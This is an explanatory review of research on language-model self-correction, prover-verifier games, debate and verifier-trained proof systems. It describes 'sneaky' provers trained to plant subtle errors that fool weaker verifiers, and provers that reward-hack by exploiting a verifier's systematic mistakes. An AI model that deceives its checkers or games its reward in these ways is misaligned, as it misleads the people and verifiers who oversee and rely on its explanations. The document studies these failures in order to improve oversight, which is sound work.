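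Reflexion's results show how much outside information can matter. It improved the average score on all four datasets in the table when it had external tools, but lowered three of those scores by at least ten points when it didn't.

Stav and colleagues suggest that self-correction works best where a model can check an answer against explicit conditions. They had five models answer, then revise without feedback. One task was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true, which can be very hard to do but is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task rose from 76% to 94%, and it changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

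On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a varied set of reasoning problems, Haiku changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy barely moved. Only 35% of its answers were right at first, so it changed well over a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro started at 84% accuracy, corrected a quarter of its wrong answers and changed 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a gain of one percentage point.

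Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy each type of BBEH problem is to check. Gains tended to be larger for the types rated easier (a rank correlation of 0.65). This fits the explanation, though it depends on the models' judgement. The study compared revised answers only with a single first attempt, so it doesn't show whether revising is a better use of computing time than taking a vote among several attempts.

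Self-correction can fail even when answers are easy to check. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. A solution takes seconds to check, but one round of Self-Refine cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 85% to 52%, because it corrected 5% of all answers and spoiled 38%. The same method raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, which had far fewer right answers to lose, from 17% to 34%.

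Some of these losses may reflect badly formatted output. Another method, in which the model writes itself a checklist, took o3-mini from 87% to zero on the same game. That looks more like a technical failure than a new mistake on every puzzle. Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the problem as a list of variables and constraints before solving it again. With this method, DeepSeek-R1 spoiled only 11% of answers and corrected 12%.

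Mara's explanation contains both kinds of task. A model can reliably recompute the number of months between two dates. It has much less basis for reconsidering whether two months away should count as a break, and it might replace a sound reading of the rule with a worse one.

### Do stronger models fix fewer of their own errors?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separately measured how well models detect, locate and repair their own errors. Three models each attempted 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K. Li then asked each model whether its wrong solutions were correct, and separately told it to check and correct them. In another test, the model first named the step where it thought the error was, and was then given that step as a hint.

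| Model | First answers right | Errors detected | Errors corrected | Corrected with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 (17%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 (27%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 (29%) | 19 of 148 (13%) |

Li calls this an "accuracy-correction paradox" because the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li proposes that strong models make few arithmetic errors, so their remaining errors come from misreading the problem or from bad logic, which are harder to fix. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its own errors as calculation errors, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-Chat.

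The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek-Chat's result rests on five corrections out of 30. If it corrected errors at the same rate as the other two models combined, it would have made five or fewer corrections about 12% of the time. All three models are also old.

Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected. It seems to have fixed many of them just by solving the problem again. Li also reports that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected more errors with them. The other two models may have done worse because their hints pointed to the wrong step.

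Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored perfectly on detection. We also don't know how many right answers the models would have changed to wrong ones. If DeepSeek-Chat had done this to five of its 470 right answers, or about 1%, it would have cancelled out its five corrections.

Small models struggle to fix their errors even when they are told that they are wrong. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed eight small models their wrong reasoning together with the correct answer. Each model wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then used it to retry the question. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only questions they had answered wrongly and so could not lose any correct answers. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan treat this gain as an upper limit on what such models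 could do unaided, which may go too far because writing a useful hint without giving away the answer is a separate skill. The result is still consistent with the *Feedback Friction* experiments, in which larger models also failed to use good feedback fully.

### Training a model to judge its own proofs

All these experiments used prompts to get models to correct themselves, but training can teach the skill directly. Google DeepMind's SCoRe, an early example from 2024, used reinforcement learning on data the model had generated. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's SCoRe teaches AI to fix some of its own mistakes*, SCoRe's first phase trained the model to correct itself on a second attempt while keeping its first attempt similar to the original model's.

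In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to criticise its own mathematical proofs. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

The researchers first trained a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematical experts grade a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a mostly sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The verifier listed each proof's faults and predicted its grade, and its reward was higher the closer its prediction was to the expert's grade.

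This reward gives a verifier full marks for correctly grading a flawed proof 0, even if the verifier invented the fault it describes. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and used those grades to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a right grade with invented reasons earned little. The criticisms' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it.

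The last step was to train the prover, which writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Let *s* be the verifier's grade for the proof, *s′* the grade that the prover gives itself, and *m* the meta-verifier's score for the prover's assessment. If the output is in the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

A prover receives no reward for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, but it receives 0.24 if it accurately describes the proof's faults. For a proof with minor errors, it receives up to 0.62 if its assessment is accurate and at most 0.50 if it rates the proof as perfect. If it fixes the errors first and then gives the proof full marks, it receives 1. The prover therefore has an incentive to find and repair faults before it finishes.

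As the prover improved, the verifier often missed the flaws in its proofs on a single reading. Shao and colleagues therefore ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check the faults it reported. They gave a proof a low grade if enough faults were confirmed and full marks if none were. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic grades replaced all expert grading. Shao and colleagues report that the grades agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

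For the hardest competition problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, plus part of a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90.

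Unnamed mathematical experts graded these proofs, and the paper mentions no official marking by the competitions. The results are still much better evidence than the paper's charts of improvement over repeated revisions, because the scores in those charts came from the model's own verifier.

### Systems that generate, verify and revise

A model can also check itself without special training if a program sends its drafts back to it with a separate prompt. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites a system that does this with models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems, far more than those models solved alone.

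Google DeepMind applied the same idea to research mathematics with Aletheia, which Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. One part of the system writes a solution, a second verifies it and a third revises it, until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. All three use a Gemini model, with access to web search. The verifier sees the solution without the long chain of thought that led to it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues found that this separation helps the model recognise flaws it missed while writing. They suggest that training may have rewarded confident guesses, or that a long chain of thought makes a wrong solution look better supported than it is.

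On 30 Olympiad-level problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, and human graders gave them an average score of 96%. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of those answers right. Declining to answer helps mathematicians because checking a bad proof wastes their time.

Results on open problems were much worse. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as unsolved. It returned 212 answers, and mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Only 13 answered the question he intended, and some of these repeated published work.

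The same base model without Aletheia's separate verifier solved 8 of those 13 problems, using about twice as much computing per problem. This comparison favours Aletheia, since the researchers chose the 13 problems because Aletheia had solved them.

A newer version did better on FirstProof, ten questions that mathematicians had solved in their own research but whose answers they had not yet published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the system twice with different base models. Both times, it answered the same six questions and declined the other four. At least two academic mathematicians, some with ties to Google, judged the answers to each question. By majority opinion, four answers were right in one run and five in the other. Each of the six questions had an accepted answer from at least one run, though two of the seven experts on Problem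 8 thought its proof left out too much detail.

The headline figure of six out of ten therefore reflects some human help. The researchers used their own expertise to pick the better answer for each problem, a choice the verifier had not made.

Other systems from 2026 divide the work further. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, in which several workers build a shared collection of facts that a separate language model reviews. This lets the system attempt longer arguments, but if the reviewer misses a false fact, many later proofs can rest on it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent flags possible errors and another confirms them, much like DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier. *QED* (2026) produced complete solutions to 5 of 18 research projects that experts proposed.

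### Do the writer and the checker share blind spots?

If a model writes a proof and a copy of the model checks it, both may overlook the same error. More checks by the same model would then help less than you would expect from their number, as happened with Kong and colleagues' verifier.

DeepSeek's training could make the problem worse. The reward formula compares the prover's assessment with the verifier's grade, not with the proof's actual quality. If the verifier misses a flaw and sets *s* to 1, the prover earns the full reward for calling the proof perfect and only 0.76 for calling it worthless. The automatic grading also gives full marks to any proof in which the verifier finds no fault, so a proof with a flaw that the verifier never detects enters the verifier's own training data marked as correct.

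However, the experts who graded DeepSeek's competition proofs confirmed that its proofs of the fully solved problems, which had passed all 64 checks, were correct. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults. Aletheia's results also show that a model can notice errors in its own solution when it reads it afresh. Serious shared blind spots seem less common on competition problems, which use a limited range of familiar techniques.

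A merely imperfect verifier could have passed the 137 flawed Erdős answers, so they are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they seem. Aletheia returned nothing for 488 other problems. If it had no correct proof for any of those, a flawed proof eventually passed on about 22% of the problems it failed to solve. Because Aletheia could solve so few problems, even that rate leaves more wrong proofs than right ones among those it accepts. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to test Aletheia's verifier and an equally accurate one from an unrelated model on the same proofs.

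The answer to FirstProof Problem 7 is a more direct example. Aletheia's first run used a formula that holds only under a finiteness condition, which the proof had not established, and the verifier accepted the proof. In a separate review, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which uses the same base model, rated the proof fixable and revised it, but the final version still had the gap. The same review rejected an answer to Problem 3 that the second run's verifier had accepted, so a further check by a related model sometimes helps.

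The objection is probably strongest for misread questions. In the 50 Erdős answers that solved the wrong problem, the mathematics was correct, so a verifier that read the question the same way had nothing to reject. A model that takes "two years of continuous residence" to mean two years in total could likewise recheck every date in Mara's file and approve its explanation each time.

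## Can training make explanations easier to check?

The methods described so far are mostly meant to improve how a model's explanations are checked or revised after it writes them. Researchers can also train a model to write explanations that are easier for a verifier to check. Ideally, a model trained this way would say directly that Mara never moved away and cite her electricity bills, so a hurried caseworker could confirm each claim.

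### Why the verifier should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea on toy problems with two small neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even when the correct answer is no. When the correct answer is yes, both do best if the prover sends evidence that the verifier can confirm, but when it is no, the prover does best by misleading the verifier. To do well in both cases, the verifier has to learn which evidence the prover can't fake.

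What the players learn depends on which one settles on a strategy first. If the prover goes first and the verifier adapts, the verifier can use any pattern in the prover's messages to tell "yes" questions from "no" questions. The prover's best strategy is then to send messages that carry no information, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". If the verifier goes first, before it sees the question, it can adopt a strict rule for what counts as proof. The prover then gains by supplying real proof whenever it exists.

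Game theorists call the stable outcome of this second arrangement a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The verifier chooses its strategy anticipating the prover's best response, and neither can then do better by changing. Anil and colleagues prove that these equilibria are exactly the complete and sound strategies, as long as the verifier is capable of following one. If both players choose at once, there is also a useless stable outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover, so the prover has no reason to send useful messages.

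In one experiment, the verifier network had to report the colour of a plus sign in small red and blue images. It could see only part of each image, so it relied on the prover network for the location to check. The prover learned to send the position of the plus. When the plus was the wrong colour, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

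A verifier can do well in training without checking anything, for example by noticing a quirk in how the prover writes when it is lying. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and tried to fool it, both by training the prover further and by adjusting the messages directly. The verifier still rejected nearly all false claims, whereas a verifier trained with an always-honest prover rejected none.

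### The game with language models

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions of grade-school maths problems. Their prover is a large model from the GPT-4 family, used with two prompts. The "helpful" prompt asks for a detailed correct solution, while the "sneaky" one also tells the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The verifier is a smaller model from the same family that reads a problem and one solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover was trained with about a thousand times as much compute as the verifier, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

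Training alternates between the two models. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both. The researchers then freeze it and train the prover by reinforcement learning. Both models start afresh in every round. Only the provers' solutions carry over, as training data for the next verifier, which can then learn from tricks that fooled the previous one.

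The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the final answer fits the assigned role. A right answer fits the helpful role and a wrong answer fits the sneaky one. Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

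The helpful prover gets the highest reward for right answers that the verifier finds unusually convincing, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones. Oddly, a helpful prover gets −1 for a right answer that the verifier scores below average, but only −0.3 for a wrong answer that it scores 0.3 above average. Kirchner and colleagues chose to put convincing the verifier ahead of being right because training went better that way.

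Another version of the reward gave a fixed penalty to any answer that didn't fit the prover's role and otherwise equalled the verifier's score. Under it, the helpful and sneaky provers developed styles so different that a tiny classifier could tell them apart. The verifier could presumably do the same, and would then learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of checking whether it was right.

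### What the theorem leaves out

Kirchner and colleagues prove a result much like the earlier one. In their game, a verifier-leading equilibrium exists exactly when the completeness and soundness conditions hold. If the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover could increase its reward by submitting it, and the verifier would do worse. A verifier that makes no mistakes at equilibrium therefore can't give credit to any wrong solution. Conversely, if the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one, no player gains by changing strategy.

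The proof assumes that a prover can follow any rule for turning problems into solutions, so the sneaky prover always finds any weakness in the verifier. A real prover searches for a limited time among text a language model is likely to write. The theorem also describes an equilibrium without showing how to reach it, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of finding one with neural networks. They alternate between training the provers and the verifier to try to get close to one.

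The proof also assumes that some verifier makes no mistakes. A sufficiently capable verifier could meet this assumption by solving every problem itself and comparing final answers, without reading the explanation. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether training makes explanations easier for a weak verifier, or a person, to check.

### What happened when people judged the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model for correctness alone, using a program that compared its final answers with the known ones. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. The decline was steepest on problems that the model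 couldn't reliably solve, where human checking is most useful.

The game gave better results, with contractors judging the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were as legible as those the model wrote at the start, soon after light training on human-written mathematics. The model had also gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone. These results don't show that the game makes explanations clearer than people's own.

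The main study used 75 contractors, who made almost 16,000 judgements without calculators or scratch paper. The researchers left out four contractors whose performance looked like guessing, as well as problems on which a model's attempts were all right or all wrong. A more accurate model probably gets mixed results on harder problems, so selecting problems this way may have made correctness training look worse for legibility than it was. This can't easily explain the whole pattern, because contractors' judgements improved during the game even as the prover became more accurate.

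The comparison also depends on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness training earlier and kept a less accurate but more legible model. The fairest test would compare the game-trained model with a correctness-trained model stopped at the same accuracy. If the two were similarly legible, the game would have little advantage.

A more serious problem affects an earlier pilot study, in which ten contractors judged solutions over about a month, with a one-minute limit, and saw those from early rounds first. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. The contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round. The researchers take this as a sign that flaws that fool a small verifier also fool people, though fatigue could have caused the same decline. The main study provides better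 evidence, but only about the helpful prover.

Some of the sneaky solutions contain errors that a hurried reader might miss. In one, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and does everything else correctly. But another solution that the verifier scored highly, also from late in the fourth round, makes the more obvious error of giving November 11 days.

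### How much weaker should the verifier be?

The size of the verifier affects what the prover learns. Training went similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Kirchner and colleagues also trained new sneaky provers to attack verifiers in a range of sizes, and the larger verifiers in that range were harder to fool.

Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that range. One solution from this run begins with several sentences about defining "some useful concepts" and then answers a question about a man's age with "385 dollars". The verifier was probably too weak to tell a good solution from a bad one, so the prover could not learn to write good ones from its scores.

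Training failed in a different way when the verifier was as large as the prover. The verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, which is similar to the worry about models that check their own proofs. The evidence is limited because the human judgements for this case come from the flawed pilot, and better training settings might have helped both the smallest and the largest verifiers.

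The result suggests that a benefits office should use explanations from a model trained against a verifier with some of the caseworker's limitations. Nobody knows how to choose a verifier that matches a caseworker's abilities, and a small model's weaknesses may differ from hers. For example, it may struggle with arithmetic she finds easy but recall a statute she has never read.

### The legibility tax

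The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be easy to check as well as correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the model OpenAI trained with a prover-verifier game at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

The accuracy lost to this tax can easily outweigh the benefit of easier checking. Suppose a caseworker reading the legible model's explanations accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, like the verifier in the earlier arithmetic, and her error rates double with the other model. Out of 100 answers from each model, she accepts 8 wrong ones either way, but she accepts 64 right ones from the more accurate model and only 54 from the legible one. She therefore does better with the explanations that are harder to read.

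If the questions are so hard that both models get only 20 out of 100 right, 53% of the answers she accepts from the legible model are right, compared with 33% from the other. Giving up some accuracy for legibility makes most sense when nobody can count on the model being right, or when it might be trying to deceive. These error rates are invented, but the same calculation with measured rates would be more useful than comparing accuracy alone.

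Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem without restrictions and having a second turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They trained a solver only for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check.

In one role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In the other, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. As in OpenAI's game, the verifier learns to distinguish solutions with right answers from solutions with wrong ones, and the translator and verifier train in alternating rounds. Kim and Lee prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier meets the completeness and soundness conditions. Their completeness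 condition applies only when the solver's answer is right, so it can still hold when the solver sometimes errs.

They tested the method on 1,024 grade-school maths problems, with Llama 2 7B as the solver and translator and Qwen2 1.5B as the verifier.

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
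| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The scores of the solver and the translated version differ by about one problem, so the tax has almost disappeared. But this was almost guaranteed once the translator learned to copy the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Any remaining tax would appear as correct answers whose translations the verifier or a person still can't follow. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and they publish samples.

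The 22.3% is also a weak baseline. It is nearly 35 points below the solver, compared with a gap of 20 points in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee admit that their version of the original game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, and that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. The translator starts from a complete solution. A fairer test would let the original prover work through the problem first and train only the proof that follows.

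Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer. A translation can meet this definition without being faithful in the sense used here, because the translator may replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument. If the solver approved Mara because of her postcode, the translator could write a clear case based on her lease, and the translation would still meet their definition.

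The translator also has to produce a translation when the solver is wrong, which happens on 43% of the test problems. During training, Kim and Lee penalise it for making a wrong answer more convincing than its other attempts do. However, the penalty is a fixed 2 points for a below-average score, while for an above-average score it equals the standardised score, which can't exceed about 1.7 with four attempts. The translator is therefore penalised less for an above-average translation of a wrong answer than for a below-average one, and the verifier has to catch the persuasive errors that result.

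### When the label covers only the final answer

The most important objection to both games is that training can reward a bad argument for a right answer, because the labels cover only the final answer. If Mara qualifies, the helpful prover can earn a reward for the explanation that skips the continuity requirement, and the verifier learns from a label that marks it correct. Both models then learn to treat two years in total as sufficient.

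The sneaky prover doesn't fix this, because it earns reward only for wrong answers. Training doesn't reward it for finding faulty arguments that lead to right answers, so the verifier never gets deliberately difficult examples of them. A verifier could become very good at rejecting wrong answers and still be easily fooled by faulty reasoning when the answer is right.

Still, the labels contain some information about reasoning. A verifier too weak to solve the problem has to judge the answer from the text, and in a multi-step calculation the most reliable evidence is whether each step is right. Superficial clues, such as a confident tone, stop working once the sneaky prover learns to imitate them. This probably explains why training with only answer labels and a small verifier produced solutions that people could follow.

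The share of flawed explanations among those labelled correct depends on how often bad reasoning leads to a right answer. Suppose 70 of 100 explanations are sound and 30 are flawed. If a flawed calculation reaches the right number one time in twenty, only about 2% of the explanations labelled correct are flawed. On a yes-or-no question such as Mara's eligibility, flawed reasoning might be right half the time, which would raise the share to 15 out of 85, or about 18%. Training on yes-or-no decisions would therefore reward bad arguments much more often than training on arithmetic, even if the model reasoned equally well in both.

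The human study doesn't settle the question. Contractors were told to judge the whole solution, with some leniency about language, but the study appears to have scored them against the same final-answer labels. A contractor who correctly rejected a bad argument for a right answer would have been marked wrong. One sample they saw includes the statement "the pink frog is a green toad" and derives the toad's weight from it. The final answer is right, and a reader could excuse the statement as bad wording for "weighs the same as". In a legal explanation, a similar slip could change the meaning of the argument.

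Better labels would help, and expert judgements of reasoning may be one source. In Kong and colleagues' experiments on proofs, rewarding the right criticisms caught more flaws than rewarding verdicts alone. However, expert judgements cost far more than an answer key, and Kirchner and colleagues could use so many examples because a program labelled them.

### Proofs for a verifier with a guarantee

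Weak labels are not a problem if a program can check the explanation, because nobody has to train a verifier. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains models to convince a hand-written program that has been mathematically proved sound. This guarantee, which OpenAI's learned verifier lacks, holds for every question and every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power that knows exactly how the program works.

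Their example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. For 1,071 and 462 it is 21. The model outputs this answer and a proof consisting of two numbers, here −3 and 7, such that

$$(-3)\times 1{,}071 + 7\times 462 = 21$$

The program checks this equation and checks that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. The program doesn't have to search for the answer or use any information about the model.

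Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if the checking program accepts its answer with probability at least β on typical inputs. If the program accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most *s*, the model must be right with probability at least β − *s*. For greatest common divisors, *s* is zero. They tested a very small model, with 6.3 million parameters, on 1,000 pairs of numbers.

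| Training | Right answer | Right answer with valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Example proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Example proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Example proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove its answers lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The larger problem was correct answers without a valid proof, which made up 38.5% of cases after training on plain example proofs. Adding the first steps of the standard method for finding the two numbers to these examples reduced this to 2.6%. Reinforcement learning also helped, but it took millions of training steps instead of 100,000.

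An acceptance therefore establishes that the answer is correct, but a rejection is little evidence that it is wrong. This suits high-stakes decisions, though few decisions can be checked this way. Amit and colleagues train a separate model for each task, and each task also needs its own verifier, which someone has to design. In Mara's case, such a verifier could confirm only the arithmetic on her dates and income.

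Amit and colleagues also note that developers now widely train large language models with a related method, reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards". In OpenAI's correctness-only training, a program checked only the final answer, and the solutions became unreadable. Having an answer that a program can check doesn't ensure that people can check the explanation.

### Training models to debate

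In debate, a second model looks for flaws in the first one's argument. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. One copy of Llama 3 8B defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one, both using quotations from the story. Each gave an opening speech, read its opponent's opening and replied. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human judgements of earlier debates.

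The training compares two possible speeches for the same side and makes the debater more likely to give the one that leaves the judge more confident in that side's answer. The reward comes entirely from the judge, so calculating it doesn't require an answer key. The researchers did use one to choose the right and wrong answers that the debaters defended.

Arnesen and colleagues found that debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. They compared this with "consultancy", in which a model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. The judge did not become more accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This fits the intuition that a lone advocate benefits from any argument that persuades the judge, while a debater has to expect a reply.

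The replies may matter less than this suggests. Most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy disappeared when the judge read separate one-sided arguments for both answers together, so much of the benefit came from seeing a case for each answer. But the judge's accuracy with this setup didn't rise as the consultants became more persuasive, so debate still had an advantage as a training method.

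OpenAI's verifier also sees one solution at a time, much like a judge in consultancy, yet the game made solutions more legible. This is probably because the verifier is retrained on answer labels between rounds, whereas Arnesen and colleagues' judge stayed fixed. Debate may be more useful where such labels don't exist, as in many legal and policy questions.

It is less clear whether debate training made the explanations themselves better to read. Arnesen and colleagues found signs that it encouraged stronger arguments than consultancy did, but in their published example a fully trained debater repeats "It's not big, but" dozens of times in the middle of a quotation.

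Debate also has an advantage when the judge can't see all the information, one it may lack when the judge can. In Mara's case, an opponent with access to her file could quote the two months without electricity use, which would be decisive new evidence to a caseworker who had never seen the file. If the caseworker already had the whole file, the opponent could only help the caseworker notice what was in it.

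### Evidence from harder tasks

Both prover-verifier games with language models used grade-school maths, so their results may not apply to problems where even good explanations are long and hard to follow. The most similar large-scale work is DeepSeekMath-V2, which trained a prover against a learned verifier on competition proofs. The verifier graded the reasoning as well as the answer, but training included no sneaky prover, and the experts assessed whether the proofs were correct, not whether they had become easier to check.

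Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on harder problems where the judge sees everything. They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic free to agree or disagree assessed it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

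The critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. On a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, the score rose by 14 points with the larger Qwen3.5 models on programming. On the puzzles, it rose by 14 points with Gemini models and 16 with Claude Opus models. The Qwen gain fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The score barely changed in the other two pairings, both on programming.

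Most of the improvement came from the judge catching more wrong answers. In the three pairings that benefited, its rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. The critic often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the proposed program would fail. One critique worked about as well as a longer exchange, so a benefits office using this method could probably skip the rebuttals and save most of the expense.

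Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the critique. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critique. The explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it, and the three that showed a gain also involved the most capable models.

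Elasky and colleagues did not train any of these models to debate. Their results show that a critic can improve the verdicts available for training on harder tasks, particularly by reducing rewards for wrong answers. To find out whether a prover trained on those verdicts would write explanations that are easier to check, researchers would need to run something like OpenAI's timed human study on problems of this difficulty.

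## Do models trained against a verifier learn to exploit its mistakes?

A prover trained on a verifier's verdicts can raise its reward by writing wrong explanations that the verifier accepts. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a program or judge computes it instead of doing the intended task.

In a typical set-up, the model writes several outputs for the same problem and the verifier gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0. Training then makes each output more or less likely according to its advantage:

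$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose Mara does not qualify, and the model writes eight explanations of her case. The verifier accepts only one, in which the model argues that two years in total is enough. That explanation has an advantage of about 2.5, and the other seven have about −0.35 each. The formula uses only the verifier's verdicts, so a false acceptance changes the model as much as a deserved one. If the model had resubmitted explanations without training, the false acceptance would have affected only Mara's decision. After training, the model is more likely to skip continuity for every applicant, and each new acceptance of such an explanation increases that likelihood.

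### Random and systematic errors

Some verifier mistakes do little harm. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are random with respect to everything else about the output. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is 0.9 for a correct output and 0.2 for a wrong one. Training still pushes the model towards correct outputs, but the signal is weaker than with a perfect verifier.

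Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections for random errors. In the notation used earlier, where τ and *f* are the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, the simpler one replaces each reward with

$$\frac{r - f}{\tau - f}$$

An acceptance now counts for 1.14 and a rejection for −0.29, so the average reward is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. With simulated random errors, both corrections brought maths scores close to those reached with error-free rewards.

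Systematic errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and built particular mistakes into an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier made no mistakes, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors slowed the improvement but barely changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models stopped using that format. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning, and one model switched to Chinese.

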